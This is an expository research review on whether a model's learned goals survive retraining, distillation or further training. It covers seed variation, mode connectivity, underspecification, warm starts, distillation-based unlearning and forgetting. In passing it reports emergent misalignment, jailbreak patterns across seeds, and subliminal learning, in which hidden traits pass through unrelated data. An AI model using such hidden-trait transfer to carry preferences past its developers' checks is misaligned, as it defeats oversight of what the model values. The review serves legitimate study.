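An algorithm can search for the reordering that best matches one network to another. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), researchers did this first for simple networks and image classifiers, and only recently for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The paper also suggests that vision transformers are easier to match than language models. Transformers also have symmetries beyond reordering. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) accounted for three wider classes of symmetry and could then blend independently trained GPT-2 models with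 little or no rise in error, which is evidence that the models share a good deal of structure.

### The same skill in a different layer

Some differences between runs go beyond the order of the units. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how language models use a word like "marinated" to determine the sense of "lamb" in a sentence. They looked for the attention heads responsible, which are the parts of a transformer layer that control how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They used Pythia, a family of models with checkpoints released from throughout training. In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, they identified two such heads in layer 3. Zeroing the weights that direct these heads' attention hurt the model's handling of ambiguous nouns more than doing the same to other heads in that layer.

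Rivière and Trott followed nine more runs of this model, each with a different seed. All nine improved sharply at similar points, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of training. But the head that attended most to the clue was in layer 3 in roughly half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. Permutation symmetry cannot account for this difference, since it reorders units only within a layer. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that simpler heads, which attend to the previous token, also appeared at consistent times but in varying locations in the network.

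These models are tiny and the skill is narrow. Still, if a skill this basic can end up in a different layer after retraining, a developer who knew where a preference sat in the old model would have little reason to look for it in the same place in the new one. To check whether the preference survived, the developer would have to compare how the two models behave.

### How far apart the predictions are

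Two networks with very different weights could still match in the probability they give each word, and they would if both fitted the distribution of their training text perfectly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how close real models come to this. They computed the KL divergence between Pythia models trained from different seeds, using 4,662 tokens of held-out text and five seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The divergence went through four phases during training.

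| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Hardly changes | Little; every token gets almost the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | To use context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly | To continue patterns from earlier in the text |

Surprisingly, the models diverged in the third phase, even though each was getting better at predicting text and so moving closer to the same target. They seem to have begun using context in different ways.

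Larger models then converged again faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. If this trend continues, the seeds of leading models, which are far larger than 410 million parameters, may agree closely on average. But the models in the study converged well only on frequent tokens and function words such as "the". They converged much less on nouns and verbs, and on rare tokens they finished further apart than they began. A preference between explaining and recommending shows up in particular situations, and mostly in the choice of content words, where seeds agreed least.

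In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 runs with new seeds. They describe training as highly consistent across seeds, but they also identified outlier runs. Someone who retrains only once cannot easily tell whether the result is an outlier.

### When a run's outcome becomes fixed

If chance separates two runs, it would be useful to know when. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, devised a test for this. They train an image classifier for k steps and make two copies. Each copy then trains to the end on the same images, but in a different random order and with different random alterations such as crops. They blend the two finished networks weight by weight,

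W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂,

and measure the error of the blend at 30 values of α from 0 to 1. The barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two finished networks. If it is below 2 percentage points, they count the networks as linearly connected, which researchers usually take to mean that both lie in the same basin, a single low-error region of the space of possible weights. Repeating the procedure for many values of k shows how long the data order can still send a run to a different basin.

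Two networks can each work perfectly even though averaging their weights produces a network that does nothing, as in the example of networks A and B. A blend that works well therefore suggests that the two networks' weights are arranged in compatible ways.

When Frankle and colleagues made the copies before any training, the blends did no better than random guessing for every network except the smallest. ResNet-20, a small classifier, became stable after 2,000 steps, or 3% of its training. ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, took 20% of its training. Copies that split later have less time to drift apart, so for two of the networks Frankle and colleagues also trained every pair of copies for a full-length run after the split, and the results did not change.

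Within the first fifth of training, the order of the data stopped determining which basin these classifiers ended in. Continuing from a late checkpoint therefore keeps a network in the same basin, at least in networks like these, while restarting from random weights puts it in a new one.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of a network without any randomness, using the same data in the same order, and made a small change to the weights of one copy. Changing a single weight at the very start of training produced a barrier between the copies. The same changes had much less effect when made half a percent of the way through training. Reordering the units to match the copies did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions rather than the same function with its units in a different order, although a better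 matching method might still find an ordering that works. Ordinary training also has small numerical variations between runs on the same chips, so reusing the old seed would probably not reproduce the old network.

Kwok and colleagues also found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. The pattern was less consistent in language models, and for some of them, longer pre-training made the outcome of later fine-tuning less stable.

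Barriers may be less reliable evidence in large models. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) shows that widening networks is enough to improve the blend of two independent runs until it performs as well as the originals, without any reordering. One explanation, described in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, is that a blend of very wide networks behaves like an ensemble, with both networks working more or less side by side. If so, the absence of a barrier would be weak evidence that the two had learned the same thing.

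Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much a network's starting weights still affect it after training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, they varied the scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5 and compared the test accuracy of the trained image classifiers. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely changed the gap. With Adam, an algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap was only 4.3 points. Gradient descent eliminated the gap when it used well-tuned settings with momentum, a higher learning rate, steady shrinking of the weights and random alterations of the images.

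Developers use well-tuned training recipes, so the scale of the initial weights probably matters little in practice. But scale is only one property of those weights, and a recipe that removes its effect can still lead two random seeds to different basins of the loss landscape.

### One test score, many rules

The classic demonstration that this matters for behaviour is McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each run used the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

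McCoy and colleagues then tested a kind of sentence that was rare in training. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words occur in both will answer that it does. On such swaps of subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The shortcut rarely failed on the training data, so a model could score equally well with or without it, and how much a model relied on it depended on the seed. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the variation might be even greater if the pre-training were also redone.

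Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, brought the two lines of research together by blending McCoy and colleagues' models. Models that relied on word overlap blended well with one another, as did models that used syntax, but there was a barrier between the two groups. On a second task, detecting paraphrases, models deep inside one group moved deeper into it as training went on, so more training would not have changed their strategy. All of these models started from the same pre-trained weights, so a warm start does not always keep runs in one basin. A basin can also correspond to a recognisable way of deciding, which is closer to a disposition than to a skill, though a strategy for judging sentences is still far from being a goal.

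D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different networks with nearly the best possible error on data like its training data. This causes trouble when those networks behave differently on other data, because nothing in the pipeline favors one over another and the choice between them is arbitrary. The more familiar problem of bad data is different. If the data rewarded a shortcut, every run would learn it and fail in the same way.

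Some of the tests came close to measuring values. One compared five versions of BERT that differed only in the pre-training seed, scoring how far each favoured social stereotypes when it completed sentences. The overall scores, which also reflect whether the completions make sense, differed by 3.35 points. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data. In a related test on resolving pronouns, a model's accuracy was almost unrelated to how strongly it linked gender with occupation (a rank correlation of 0.08), so choosing the most accurate run would not have helped to avoid stereotypes.

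### Values and misbehaviour across seeds

More recent studies compare seeds on values directly, but nearly all vary the seed only in the later stages of training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models by five methods on data that mixed political views in eleven proportions, with three seeds. Each time, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their data. The seed made little difference to which way a model leaned, with a typical spread between seeds of 0.012 to 0.076 on a score that would match the proportion in the data if a model mirrored it.

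Cognitive biases, such as a tendency to let irrelevant framing affect a choice, varied more. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on one set of instructions with three seeds and found that some biases stayed about the same across seeds, while others were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Scores averaged over the seeds correlated strongly with those of the original fine-tuned model, so the biases followed a stable pattern that a single run could miss.

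Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave broadly. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is well known but unreliable. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with several seeds each and found it consistently in only two. In the other ten, it was either absent or appeared only with some seeds. But the outcome does not depend on chance alone. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various learning schedules to find solutions that fitted the narrow data as well without the broad misbehaviour, and found no strong examples.

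The closest evidence on whole pre-training runs concerns refusals. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared how often pairs of models refused particular requests. The correlation was 0.98 when both models were built on the same pre-training run, 0.81 when the pre-training seed differed, and 0.78 when the data differed as well. Refusal is not a goal, but the developers trained for it on purpose, and the pattern of refusals still depended more on the pre-training run than on the data.

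### What the data settle

There is a reasonable case that two runs of one pipeline will have similar goals. Training pushes both towards the same target, larger models agree with each other more than small ones do, and even models from different companies resemble each other. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) asked models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families to choose between moral considerations, and nearly all favoured care and fairness over loyalty and sanctity, although their choices shifted with how the question was asked. Wang and colleagues found the running example's preference in nearly all of their 20 models, so a new model trained on similar data would probably have it too.

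The training data may determine a preference well even if the preference has almost no effect on the test score. The opposing argument is that training checks only an average, which hardly moves even when a goal differs a great deal. Suppose one training example in 100,000 involves a choice between explaining and recommending. A network that explains 60% of the time, when the rate in the data is 90%, has a divergence of about 0.23 on those examples, as computed earlier. This adds 0.0000023 to the average error, which no developer would notice. But a run with a trillion examples would include ten million of these choices, and each would push the network towards 90%.

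Both claims are about which networks F* contains. A goal reliably survives retraining if every network in F* has it, and is at risk if only some do. Where the data leave a choice open, the architecture and the training algorithm can still push every run the same way. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, the data left open how to handle both subject–object swaps and passive sentences. Accuracy on the swaps varied enormously across the 100 models, but all of them scored between 0% and 4% on the passive sentences.

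Whether a goal survives retraining therefore depends on how often training rewarded it differently from alternative goals. The preference for explaining would probably survive in its general form, though its strength and its effect in unusual cases are less certain. A goal like the one in Salib's example is much less likely to survive, because collecting keys and opening chests earned the same reward and a new run could learn either.

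Training several networks and keeping one that passes a test for the preference would help. If half of all runs produced the preference, three runs would give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. But for a leading model, each run would mean paying for pre-training again, and the test would cover only preferences the developer had thought to check. Adding training examples in which the preference and competing preferences lead to different answers is far cheaper, and the old network can generate as many as the developer wants.

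## Distilling a network into a fresh or partly reset copy

Retraining becomes distillation when the old network generates the training examples for the new one, called the student. The student doesn't have to learn the preference for explaining from the original data, because the old network's answers already show it. This should make the preference more likely to carry over, at least on inputs like the ones the developer uses. Whether it carries over to other inputs depends a good deal on the student's starting weights.

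### Soft labels and hard labels

Each step of distillation begins with an input, such as the first half of a sentence. The teacher and student each assign a probability to every possible next token, and a loss measures how far apart their probabilities are. A gradient step then changes the student's weights to lower the loss, while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

The developer can train the student on all of the teacher's token probabilities (soft labels) or only on a token sampled from them (a hard label). The loss is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher for soft labels and −log p for a hard label, where p is the student's probability for the sampled token.

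Suppose that on some request the teacher explains 90% of the time and the student 60%, and treat the choice as a single token. The derivative of the soft loss with respect to the student's logit for explaining (the raw score from which its probability is computed) is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so the training step pushes the student towards explaining. With hard labels, the derivative is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 when the teacher explains and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 when it recommends. The average is still −0.3, but a student that trains on only a few such requests may get a misleading sample. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) needed fewer training steps to pass on a preference with soft labels than with hard ones.

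In their soft-label experiments the student writes the text itself and the teacher scores every token of it, which makes the distillation on-policy. (Developers also use this form to go on training existing weights.)

### Same answers on the data, different answers elsewhere

Both losses compare the two networks only on the distillation inputs, so they can leave some of the student's weights unconstrained. For example, suppose each network has one output and two weights, the teacher returns 2x₁ + 3x₂, and x₂ is zero in every distillation input. The student's second weight then has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent never changes it.

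| | Starting weights | Weights after distillation | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| Student from random weights | (0.1, −0.2) | (2, −0.2) | 2 | −0.2 |
| Student from an older network | (1, 5) | (2, 5) | 2 | 5 |

All three agree perfectly on the data. On the input (0, 1), each student does whatever its starting weights did. For a linear layer of any size, gradient descent on the squared error ends at

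W_S = W_T Π + W₀(I − Π),

where W₀ is the student's starting matrix and Π projects onto the directions that occur in the distillation inputs. The teacher determines the first term and the start determines the second.

Deep networks are less tidy, because most weights affect the output for most inputs, so training on one kind of input also changes the response to others. Even so, their students do diverge from their teachers. In *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues gave each student the same architecture as its teacher and new random weights. The students were often more accurate than the teacher, so they must have disagreed with it on some inputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), by Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, examined this disagreement directly and found that students often failed to match the teacher's predictions closely even when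 they had the capacity to do so, and that a closer match did not always make the student more accurate.

Disagreements between the copy and the original network are acceptable, and may even be welcome, when the aim is a better image classifier. But anyone trying to preserve a goal has to check which inputs the two networks disagree on.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student model can inherit a preference from data in which the preference doesn't show, an effect they called subliminal learning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) describe the set-up in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. A researcher gives a language model a trait, such as a love of owls, and has it write lists of numbers. The researcher then filters out anything connected with owls and trains a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy comes to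 favour owls too.

The effect can be very large. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a hidden preference for cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the model chose the cat 3.1% of the time before training and 91.1% after training on the biased teacher's numbers. A control trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers chose it 2.9% of the time.

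Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. In Tang and colleagues' summary, it holds that under suitable conditions gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initialization in a direction aligned with the teacher. The core of the argument is short. Let teacher and student both start at weights θ₀, and let Δ be the change that the teacher has since undergone. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀ on any distillation input. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. A gradient step on the squared difference therefore changes the student's weights by

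δ = ηJᵀJΔ, which gives δ·Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

On any input, the student's step cannot point away from Δ, the teacher's weight change. If Δ came from one small gradient step on some objective, it points in a direction that lowers that objective, so to first order the student's step cannot raise it. A student that imitates the teacher's number lists therefore also learns a little of what the teacher learned about owls. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts from different weights, because it differs from the teacher in many ways besides Δ.

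Two limits follow from the algebra. First, if the trait hardly affects the outputs on the distillation inputs, ‖JΔ‖ is close to zero and so is the guaranteed transfer. Second, the argument covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the theorem as a local statement near the shared start, which doesn't guarantee that a whole distillation run stays aligned. A teacher that has moved further from the start is easier to distinguish from it, which strengthens the signal, but practical distillation may then recover a smaller share of the movement.

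Li, Ying and colleagues tested how the student's initial weights affect distillation, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no task. They trained the teacher on digits using only the ten task outputs, then trained the student to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. A student that started with the teacher's initial weights reached 75.16% accuracy on real digits, though it had never received a digit or a label. A student with different initial weights reached 9.52%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy also fell to the level of guessing when they froze the layers shared by both sets of outputs, so the student must have acquired the digit skill through changes in those layers. Individual training steps were only weakly aligned with the digit task, but the alignment was consistently positive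 and its effect accumulated.

Unexpectedly, random noise transferred more digit skill than real digits did. In the Qwen model, numbers produced a 90.8% preference for cats, random gibberish 63.1% and medical questions 34.3%. Li, Ying and colleagues attribute this to unstructured inputs activating a wider range of internal features. If they are right, a developer who distils only on mathematics problems should expect less incidental transfer of the preference for explaining than these headline figures suggest.

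### How much the two networks have to share

Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between independently initialized models in their tests, and some researchers have concluded that transfer requires a shared starting point. Hadley and Gultepe base this argument on an experiment in which they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noised model as the parent of both teacher and student. The student's change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. This suggests that accidental features of the weights help to carry the trait, and two networks would share such features only if they started out alike. But every student in the study had the same parent as its teacher, so the study could not show whether the trait transfers between models with different parents.

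Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia models with 160 million parameters, which variously share initial weights, training data order, both or neither, and with OLMo models with a billion parameters, trained on different collections of text. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained students on 10,000 of the results. They then measured the probability that the student gave that animal on similar sentences it had not trained on.

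Most students in mismatched pairs gained little, so an average could hide real transfer in a few of them. For each pairing of base models and each animal, Tang and colleagues trained students under many settings, along with controls that learned from an untuned model's numbers. To detect transfer that an average could hide, they counted "exceedances", their term for students that give the animal a higher probability than every control in the same pairing. To estimate how many would occur by chance, they shuffled the labels "student" and "control" 20,000 times and counted again. The gain in the table is an exceeding student's probability minus that of the control with the same training settings.

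| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initialization, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not initialization | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initialization, but not text collection | 37% | 2.1 |
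| OLMo: text collection, but not initialization | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more exceedances than shuffling produced, so a shared initialization is not necessary, though it does seem to help in Pythia. The medians leave out the students that failed to beat the controls, which makes the weaker rows look better, since four-fifths of the students in the last Pythia row failed. The mix of animals, however, exaggerates the drop from 6.0 to 0.8, because dogs, which transferred best, made up more than half of the runs in the 6.0 row and a quarter in the 0.8 row. For dogs alone, the medians were 49.0 points for the same model, 10.4 with only the initialization in common and 5.6 with neither.

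In the OLMo rows, however, pairs that shared only their initialization did slightly worse than pairs that shared nothing. Across all runs, Tang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the three mismatched conditions.

In both families, transfer drops by far the most between the first row and the second. Most of it is already gone between two Pythia models that started from identical random weights but trained on the same text in a different order. This fits the evidence on seeds, where the order of the data early in training could send two runs to different basins. In practice, then, the starting point that matters is the trained network, not its initial random weights. Distilling a finished model into a checkpoint saved at the end of its pre-training corresponds to the first row, while distilling it into a network with new random weights corresponds to the last,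 even if that network trains on the same data.

With soft labels, however, every student in all four Pythia conditions beat its control, and students that were the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage. The preference also transferred between models of different sizes and families in 26 of 30 pairings. One reason is that soft labels include a probability for "bear" at every position, even in text that mentions no animals. When Tang and colleagues restricted the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and then removed 43 animal names from it, transfer fell sharply. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model, but almost none remained when a 160-million-parameter Pythia teacher trained a 410-million-parameter student.

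A student can thus pick up a trait from the probabilities the teacher assigns to words connected with it, even when the two networks are quite different. A trait can also pass through patterns with no visible connection to it, and this works much better when the networks share trained weights. For the preference for explaining, the first route is the one to rely on, because a developer can strengthen it by adding suitable prompts and using soft labels.

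Distillation may give the student a slightly different trait from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one teacher's outputs affected 30 possible answers. A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, could raise the student's log-probability for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of those, an answer from the same group of related traits did. These students all started from the teacher's checkpoint, which is the most favourable case. The difference between emerald and green is too small to matter for most purposes, but a goal that changes slightly with each distillation could end up very different after several.

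Teachers that behave alike can pass on a preference to different degrees. Tang and colleagues trained two sets of teachers to prefer bears, one using documents that mentioned bears near the beginning and the other using documents that mentioned them near the end. The two sets were about equally biased, but students of the first set acquired much less of the preference.

All of this evidence concerns one-word preferences, mostly in small models. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models needed so much training that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text. The effect also depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found it in three larger models only under low-rank fine-tuning with an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, whereas Tang and colleagues found it in a Pythia model with full fine-tuning and plain gradient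 descent. Developers therefore can't rely on subliminal learning to transfer a goal to the student, or assume that it won't.

### Starting between old and random weights

Starting a student from trained weights can help a lot, but old weights can also make a network worse at what it learns next, which is one reason to start from scratch.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a dataset until it converged, and then on all of it. They compared it with one trained on all the data from new random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started classifier did worse on new images.

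| Accuracy on new images | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet on CIFAR-10, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet on CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet on CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet on SVHN (house numbers), Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

This is surprising because both halves come from the same source, and training on the first half should, if anything, have given the network a head start. Even a few passes through the first half were enough to make the result worse. The gap almost vanished for logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers and only one low-error region.

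Ash and Adams then searched for training settings that would close the gap. Some did, but with those settings the warm-started networks took about as long to train as fresh ones. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had in effect forgotten the first round of training. This is a problem for the same-weights answer, because a run can start from the old weights and still retain very little of them.

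The remedy that Ash and Adams propose, shrink-and-perturb, resets the network part of the way. Before the new round of training, it replaces each weight θ by

λθ + p,

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and p is a small random number. At λ = 1 with no noise this is an ordinary warm start, and at λ = 0 it is a random one. In an experiment that added images 1,000 at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as starting afresh each time, with much less training.

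In their explanation, a warm-started network already fits the old examples, so those produce tiny gradients, while the new ones produce large gradients and dominate the training. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident in all its answers, so the old examples produce larger gradients again. In a simple network with L layers and no constant terms, whose units pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies every logit by λᴸ. This lowers the network's confidence but keeps its ranking of the answers. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the factor is 0.216, and a 90% preference for explaining over recommending becomes a 62% preference. The network still prefers to explain, but it needs further training on data that contain such choices to prefer it as strongly as before.

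Later work has confirmed the gap, at least for images. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, warm-started several architectures on small subsets with partly random labels. The networks could still fit new data almost perfectly but generalized worse than fresh ones. Methods designed to keep networks trainable did not help, but shrink-and-perturb was among the most effective remedies. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout*, found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, left the gap almost unchanged because it raised accuracy by about as much after a fresh start (10.1 points) as after a warm one (10.9).

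Ash and Adams found that a warm start often helps when the second dataset is small, as it usually is in fine-tuning, so these results are not a reason to stop fine-tuning language models. The penalty appears when there is enough new data to train a good network from scratch. A developer who wants to add a little mathematics can probably avoid this penalty, but one who plans to redo most of the training may have reason to reset some of the weights.

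### Distilling into a noised copy

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) combined a partial reset with distillation for nearly the opposite purpose, to make a network lose an ability. Developers can train a language model to stop displaying a dangerous ability, but a few steps of fine-tuning usually bring it back, which implies that it was still in the weights.

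Their first experiment isolates the effect of the student's starting weights. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then distilled the oracle into two students, using text in both languages. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both came to match the oracle closely, with KL divergence approaching zero. They then fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started as the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. The same happened with arithmetic, where the skill withheld from the oracle was multiplication and division.

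So two students can give nearly the same answers on the distillation data and still differ in what a little more training would bring out. A developer who measured only the divergence from the teacher would have wrongly accepted both students as equivalent. This counts against a simple form of the answer based on behaviour and checks.

The full method has three steps. Lee, Foote and colleagues first train the model to suppress the unwanted ability. They then damage a copy of it,

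θ_noised = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN,

where N is a fresh set of random weights, α sets how much of the old weights to give up and β scales the noise. Finally they distil the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills they want to keep, or has gone once through the pre-training data. The formula is shrink-and-perturb with λ = 1 − α. With α = 0 the student is the old network, and with α = β = 1 it is a random start.

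The experiments used values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with β at 0.1. The wanted skills largely came back, because the distillation trained them directly. As α rose, restoring those skills took more computation, and the hidden ability became harder to revive. For Korean, resistance to relearning grew roughly in proportion to α, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For multiplication and division, resistance changed little until α reached about 0.55. The amount of noise, β, mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining took.

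They also applied a mild version, with α = 0.25 and no noise, to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. That knowledge became harder to recover, but the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.88% on average. The researchers attribute the drop to the small amount of distillation, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pre-training data. A partial reset damages wanted and unwanted abilities alike, so too little distillation afterwards leaves some of the wanted ones impaired.

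### Goals that the data never bring out

The method is meant to erase unwanted abilities, but it can also erase goals that the developer values, because it does not distinguish between the two. In the two-weight network from earlier, suppose the student starts as a noised copy of the teacher with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The first weight returns to 2 during distillation. The second starts at about 1.2 instead of 3 and stays there, because no input tests it. A preference that no input tested would likewise be weaker in the student than in the teacher, and the training loss would not show this.

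The experiments differ from this case, however, because Lee, Foote and colleagues trained their students on Korean text, with a teacher that produced no useful Korean. The students therefore received a steady signal to respond as a network without Korean would. If a goal never comes up in the data, the loss puts no direct pressure on it either way. A student that starts from the old weights would probably keep such a goal better than the bilingual model's successor kept Korean, and that successor relearned Korean quickly. A student that starts from random weights would have no such goal to keep. But these experiments tested skills, and how fast a network relearns a skill may be a poor guide to whether it keeps a goal.

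As with retraining, the general preference for explaining should survive if the choice comes up often in the data, but exceptions to it are less likely to survive. Suppose the old model gives a plain recommendation, without explaining, whenever a user is in danger. If no distillation prompt involves danger, a fresh student has to extrapolate, and it will probably explain in those cases too, even if it matches its teacher on every prompt in the data.

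To catch such cases, the developer can run the teacher and student on the same new prompts and add the prompts where their outputs differ most to the distillation data. This finds gaps that nobody anticipated, provided the prompts are varied enough to reach them. The comparison requires the old network, which is a good reason to keep its weights after the student has replaced it.

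## Continuing to train the same weights

A developer who only wants to make the model better at mathematics would normally keep its weights and train them further. On the same-weights answer, this should also keep the preference for explaining, since most of what the network learned stays in place. Further training often leaves old behaviour intact, but it can also destroy abilities unrelated to the new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This section starts with the evidence on skills because far more studies have measured lost skills than lost values.

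### How new training overwrites old behaviour

When a network trains on a new task, the error being reduced doesn't measure performance on the old ones. In the single-layer example, a training step on one input also changed the output for every input that overlapped with it. If one of those inputs comes from an old task, later training examples don't correct its output, because the data no longer includes that task. The change from one step is usually tiny, but changes can add up over thousands of steps.

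Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers, treats each token in an example as the only acceptable one at that point. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) points out that an example shows that one answer is correct, not that every other continuation is wrong. If the developer trains on a textbook with terse solutions, each solution makes the model less likely to explain wherever it might have started to, even though nobody intended that.

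Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, prove a version of this. They model reasoning as a walk through a graph whose nodes are intermediate results. Most steps are easy ones between similar results, and a few are hard. The pre-trained model can already take the easy steps in many ways but rarely takes the hard ones. Fine-tuning on a complete solution raises the probability of every step in it, including the easy ones, and so overwrites the variety that earlier tasks relied on. A model trained this way on a sequence of tasks can forget the earlier ones. The setup is much simpler than a real network, since each step in the graph has its own weights and tasks compete only over the easy steps.

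### A measure that predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success, with no penalty for moving away from the old model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on older skills, which for the language model included common sense, general knowledge and programming.

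Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and hardly changed scores on old tasks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities. Mathematics was the worst case, with sharp losses even for small gains.

To find out what causes forgetting, the researchers used a small network so that they could repeat the experiment many times. They trained it on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The digit task was to tell odd from even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so networks with quite different outputs could all score 100%.

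The best predictor of forgetting was the average KL divergence between the old network π₀ and the new one π on inputs x from the new task:

E[ KL( π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ) ].

| Change measured | Share of the variation in forgetting it accounts for (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| The same with the two networks swapped | 0.93 |
| Size of the change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
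| Size of the weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Runs of both training methods fell on a single curve, though the fit was looser in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. The measure is convenient because it doesn't require a list of old abilities, so the developer in the running example could compute it on mathematics problems alone.

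The bottom rows of the table are evidence against the simplest form of the same-weights answer. Some runs forgot little after large weight changes, while others forgot a good deal after small ones. *RL's Razor* also tests the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a few weights, which would make it resemble an edit. The apparent sparsity came from rounding. The usual number format is too coarse to record very small updates, and with a finer format the sparsity disappeared while performance stayed the same.

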